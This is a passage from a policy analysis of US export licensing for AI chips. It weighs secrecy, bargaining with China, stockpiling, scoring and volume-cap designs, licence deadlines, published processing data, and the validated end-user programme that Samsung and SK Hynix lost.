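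That secrecy makes unequal treatment hard to detect. If BIS approves one cloud company and refuses its rival, the reason may be intelligence, a mistake or a favour, and the rival cannot tell which. The argument also depends on officials collecting the information. In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers and users, but only 54 came before a licensing decision. That is roughly one pre-licence check for every 560 applications it processed in 2025, though many applications don't need one.

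A third use of flexibility is bargaining with other governments. In 2025 BIS told suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences for sales to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The United States badly wanted the magnets, but if the software was dangerous in Chinese hands, it gave up some security to get them. If the software was not dangerous, suppliers had lost sales over an unrelated dispute. Former officials object that earlier administrations refused to trade security controls for economic concessions.

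China can use the same tactic. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on Entity List companies to businesses at least half-owned by those companies. Within weeks China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, citing that rule among its reasons, and the United States suspended the rule for a year as part of a truce. Exporters had to prepare for a major new rule, then adjust to its suspension and plan for its possible return.

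Bargaining over licences also takes time, which BIS is short of. It licensed Nvidia and the chip company Cerebras to supply the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on condition that the buyers' side matched the purchases dollar for dollar with investment in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth* notes that each case needs its own negotiation. Nazak Nikakhtar, who filled Kessler's post in Trump's first term, considers such confidential terms stricter and better than the fixed national quotas Biden had planned.

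Buyers can weaken this leverage by stockpiling. A Chinese company that fears a ban next year has a reason to buy two years' worth of chips now. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS often signals new controls while it drafts them, and that its temporary general licences then give buyers more time. Under terms that China's competition authority set in 2020, Nvidia must let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. A company with that supply can withstand a ban for a year, and by then the two governments may have made a deal.

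Stockpiling is a stronger argument against sudden policy changes than against case-by-case review. Buyers also stockpile before published rules take effect if the government announces them in advance. An individual licence at least sets a maximum quantity, so officials who suspect a buyer of hoarding can approve less.

### Designs in between

BIS could keep judging buyers individually but publish how much each factor counts. It might award up to 40 points for a buyer's independence from the military, 30 for how it screens its customers and 30 for the security of its site, and require 70 for approval. A buyer with perfect screening and security but only 5 points for independence would score 65 and fail. Its supplier could work that out before applying, and would know that hiring more guards would not raise the score.

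Front companies could read the same table and hire the guards to earn points, so BIS would need to keep the right to refuse a buyer on secret evidence, whatever its score. Exporters could accept this if officials used that right in one case out of 20, but if they used it in half of all cases, the score would be a poor guide to whether BIS would grant a licence. BIS could publish the share of cases each year without revealing any of the evidence.

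Volume caps are simpler. The January rule's 50% cap limits what China as a whole can receive, but a company planning an order needs to know how much one buyer can have. A published ceiling for each corporate group would provide that figure and also limit stockpiling. The AI Diffusion Rule would have set such limits for most of the world by giving each company a fixed amount of computing power per country, but BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. A ceiling takes officials almost no effort to apply, but it allows careful and careless buyers the same amount. It would work best as an upper limit on orders from buyers that BIS has already vetted.

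The 90-day deadline for licence decisions needs a consequence. A reviewing agency that misses its 30-day limit forfeits its objection, but nothing comparable happens when BIS overruns the 90 days. Approving overdue applications automatically would end the waiting, but it would also let some dangerous sales through, because BIS handles more than a hundred applications a day with fewer staff than before. Staff under pressure might avoid automatic approvals by returning applications without action, which BIS did more than eight times as often as it denied them in fiscal 2023. Automatic refusal would be safer for AI chips and would at least give exporters a decision to appeal, but it would let officials reject any sale by doing nothing.

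A milder default would send overdue applications to the Operating Committee, and then to the assistant secretaries above it. The committee handled 614 cases in fiscal 2023 and escalated only 45, so it can settle most disputes if it meets. Warren asked in her letter whether it still meets regularly. The number of extra cases would depend on how many applications are overdue, which BIS does not publish.

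Publishing data on processing times would put pressure on officials. The British government releases licensing figures every quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, it completed 66% of standard applications in its newer processing system within 20 working days and 92% within 60, according to its *Strategic export controls commentary*. A bill in the U.S. Congress would require BIS to report how many applications are on hold and the average and median processing times. Those figures would not reveal any company's secrets, and exporters could use them to decide whether to produce at once or wait.

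Written reasons would do more to help exporters predict the decision itself. BIS must already explain a denial as far as secrecy permits, but that may not help a company whose order it cuts from 445,000 chips to 75,000. Short public summaries, without names, could build up the body of precedent that Kaplow describes. They would take staff time to write, and so few companies buy AI chips on this scale that readers could often guess the buyer. Exporters might also object. When Congress required confidential yearly reports on some licences, a lawyer warned in Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025) that a leak could damage a company's reputation in ways a lawsuit couldn't repair. Publishing the summaries a year late, grouped by reason for refusal, would avoid most of these problems and still be useful.

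### Approved buyers

Since 2007 BIS has also run another kind of compromise, the validated end-user programme. BIS investigates a foreign company once, including its technology plans, customers and compliance system. American suppliers can then ship specified goods to the company's approved sites without a separate licence for each sale. In September 2023 the programme covered 11 companies in China with 47 sites, according to BIS's 2023 report.

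For suppliers this is close to a rule, because they can look up whether a site is on the list. Officials still exercise judgement, but only once, before anyone places an order. In Kaplow's terms, this spreads the cost of one thorough investigation over many shipments.

The South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix had this status for plants in China. On 2 September 2025 BIS published notice that it would withdraw the status from 31 December. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* counts three facilities that lost it. BIS did not accuse the companies of diverting anything, but its annual report called the arrangement a "loophole" left by the Biden administration that had let chipmaking equipment reach the plants without licences. Suppliers now need licences, which BIS can use to control how much the plants produce and how advanced their technology is.

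BIS had a reason to want that control. A chip plant operates for many years, and equipment that seemed harmless when officials approved the buyer may later help it make much better chips. But the companies had invested in expensive plants expecting to be able to maintain and upgrade them. Both are headquartered in an allied country, and they lost their status because US policy changed. An approved-buyer list reduces suppliers' uncertainty about individual sales, but it doesn't protect them if the government changes its mind about the whole arrangement.

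They did get about four months' notice, whereas BIS restricted Nvidia's H20 with immediate effect. Even four months would be too short for AI chips. In the example above, a company that had just placed its foundry order would still have five months of production left when its buyer lost approval.

BIS could promise approved buyers of AI chips a fixed term, or notice at least as long as it takes to make the chips, unless it found evidence of diversion. It would lose some leverage over Beijing and would need regular access to data centres in China, where the Congressional Research Service notes that inspections have been difficult. BIS has a precedent for getting that access in its policy of moving companies from its list of unverified buyers to the Entity List if their government failed to schedule inspections on time. By its own account, the policy eliminated the backlog of checks in China.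 The published, nearly automatic penalty gave BIS leverage that it had not gained by deciding each case separately.
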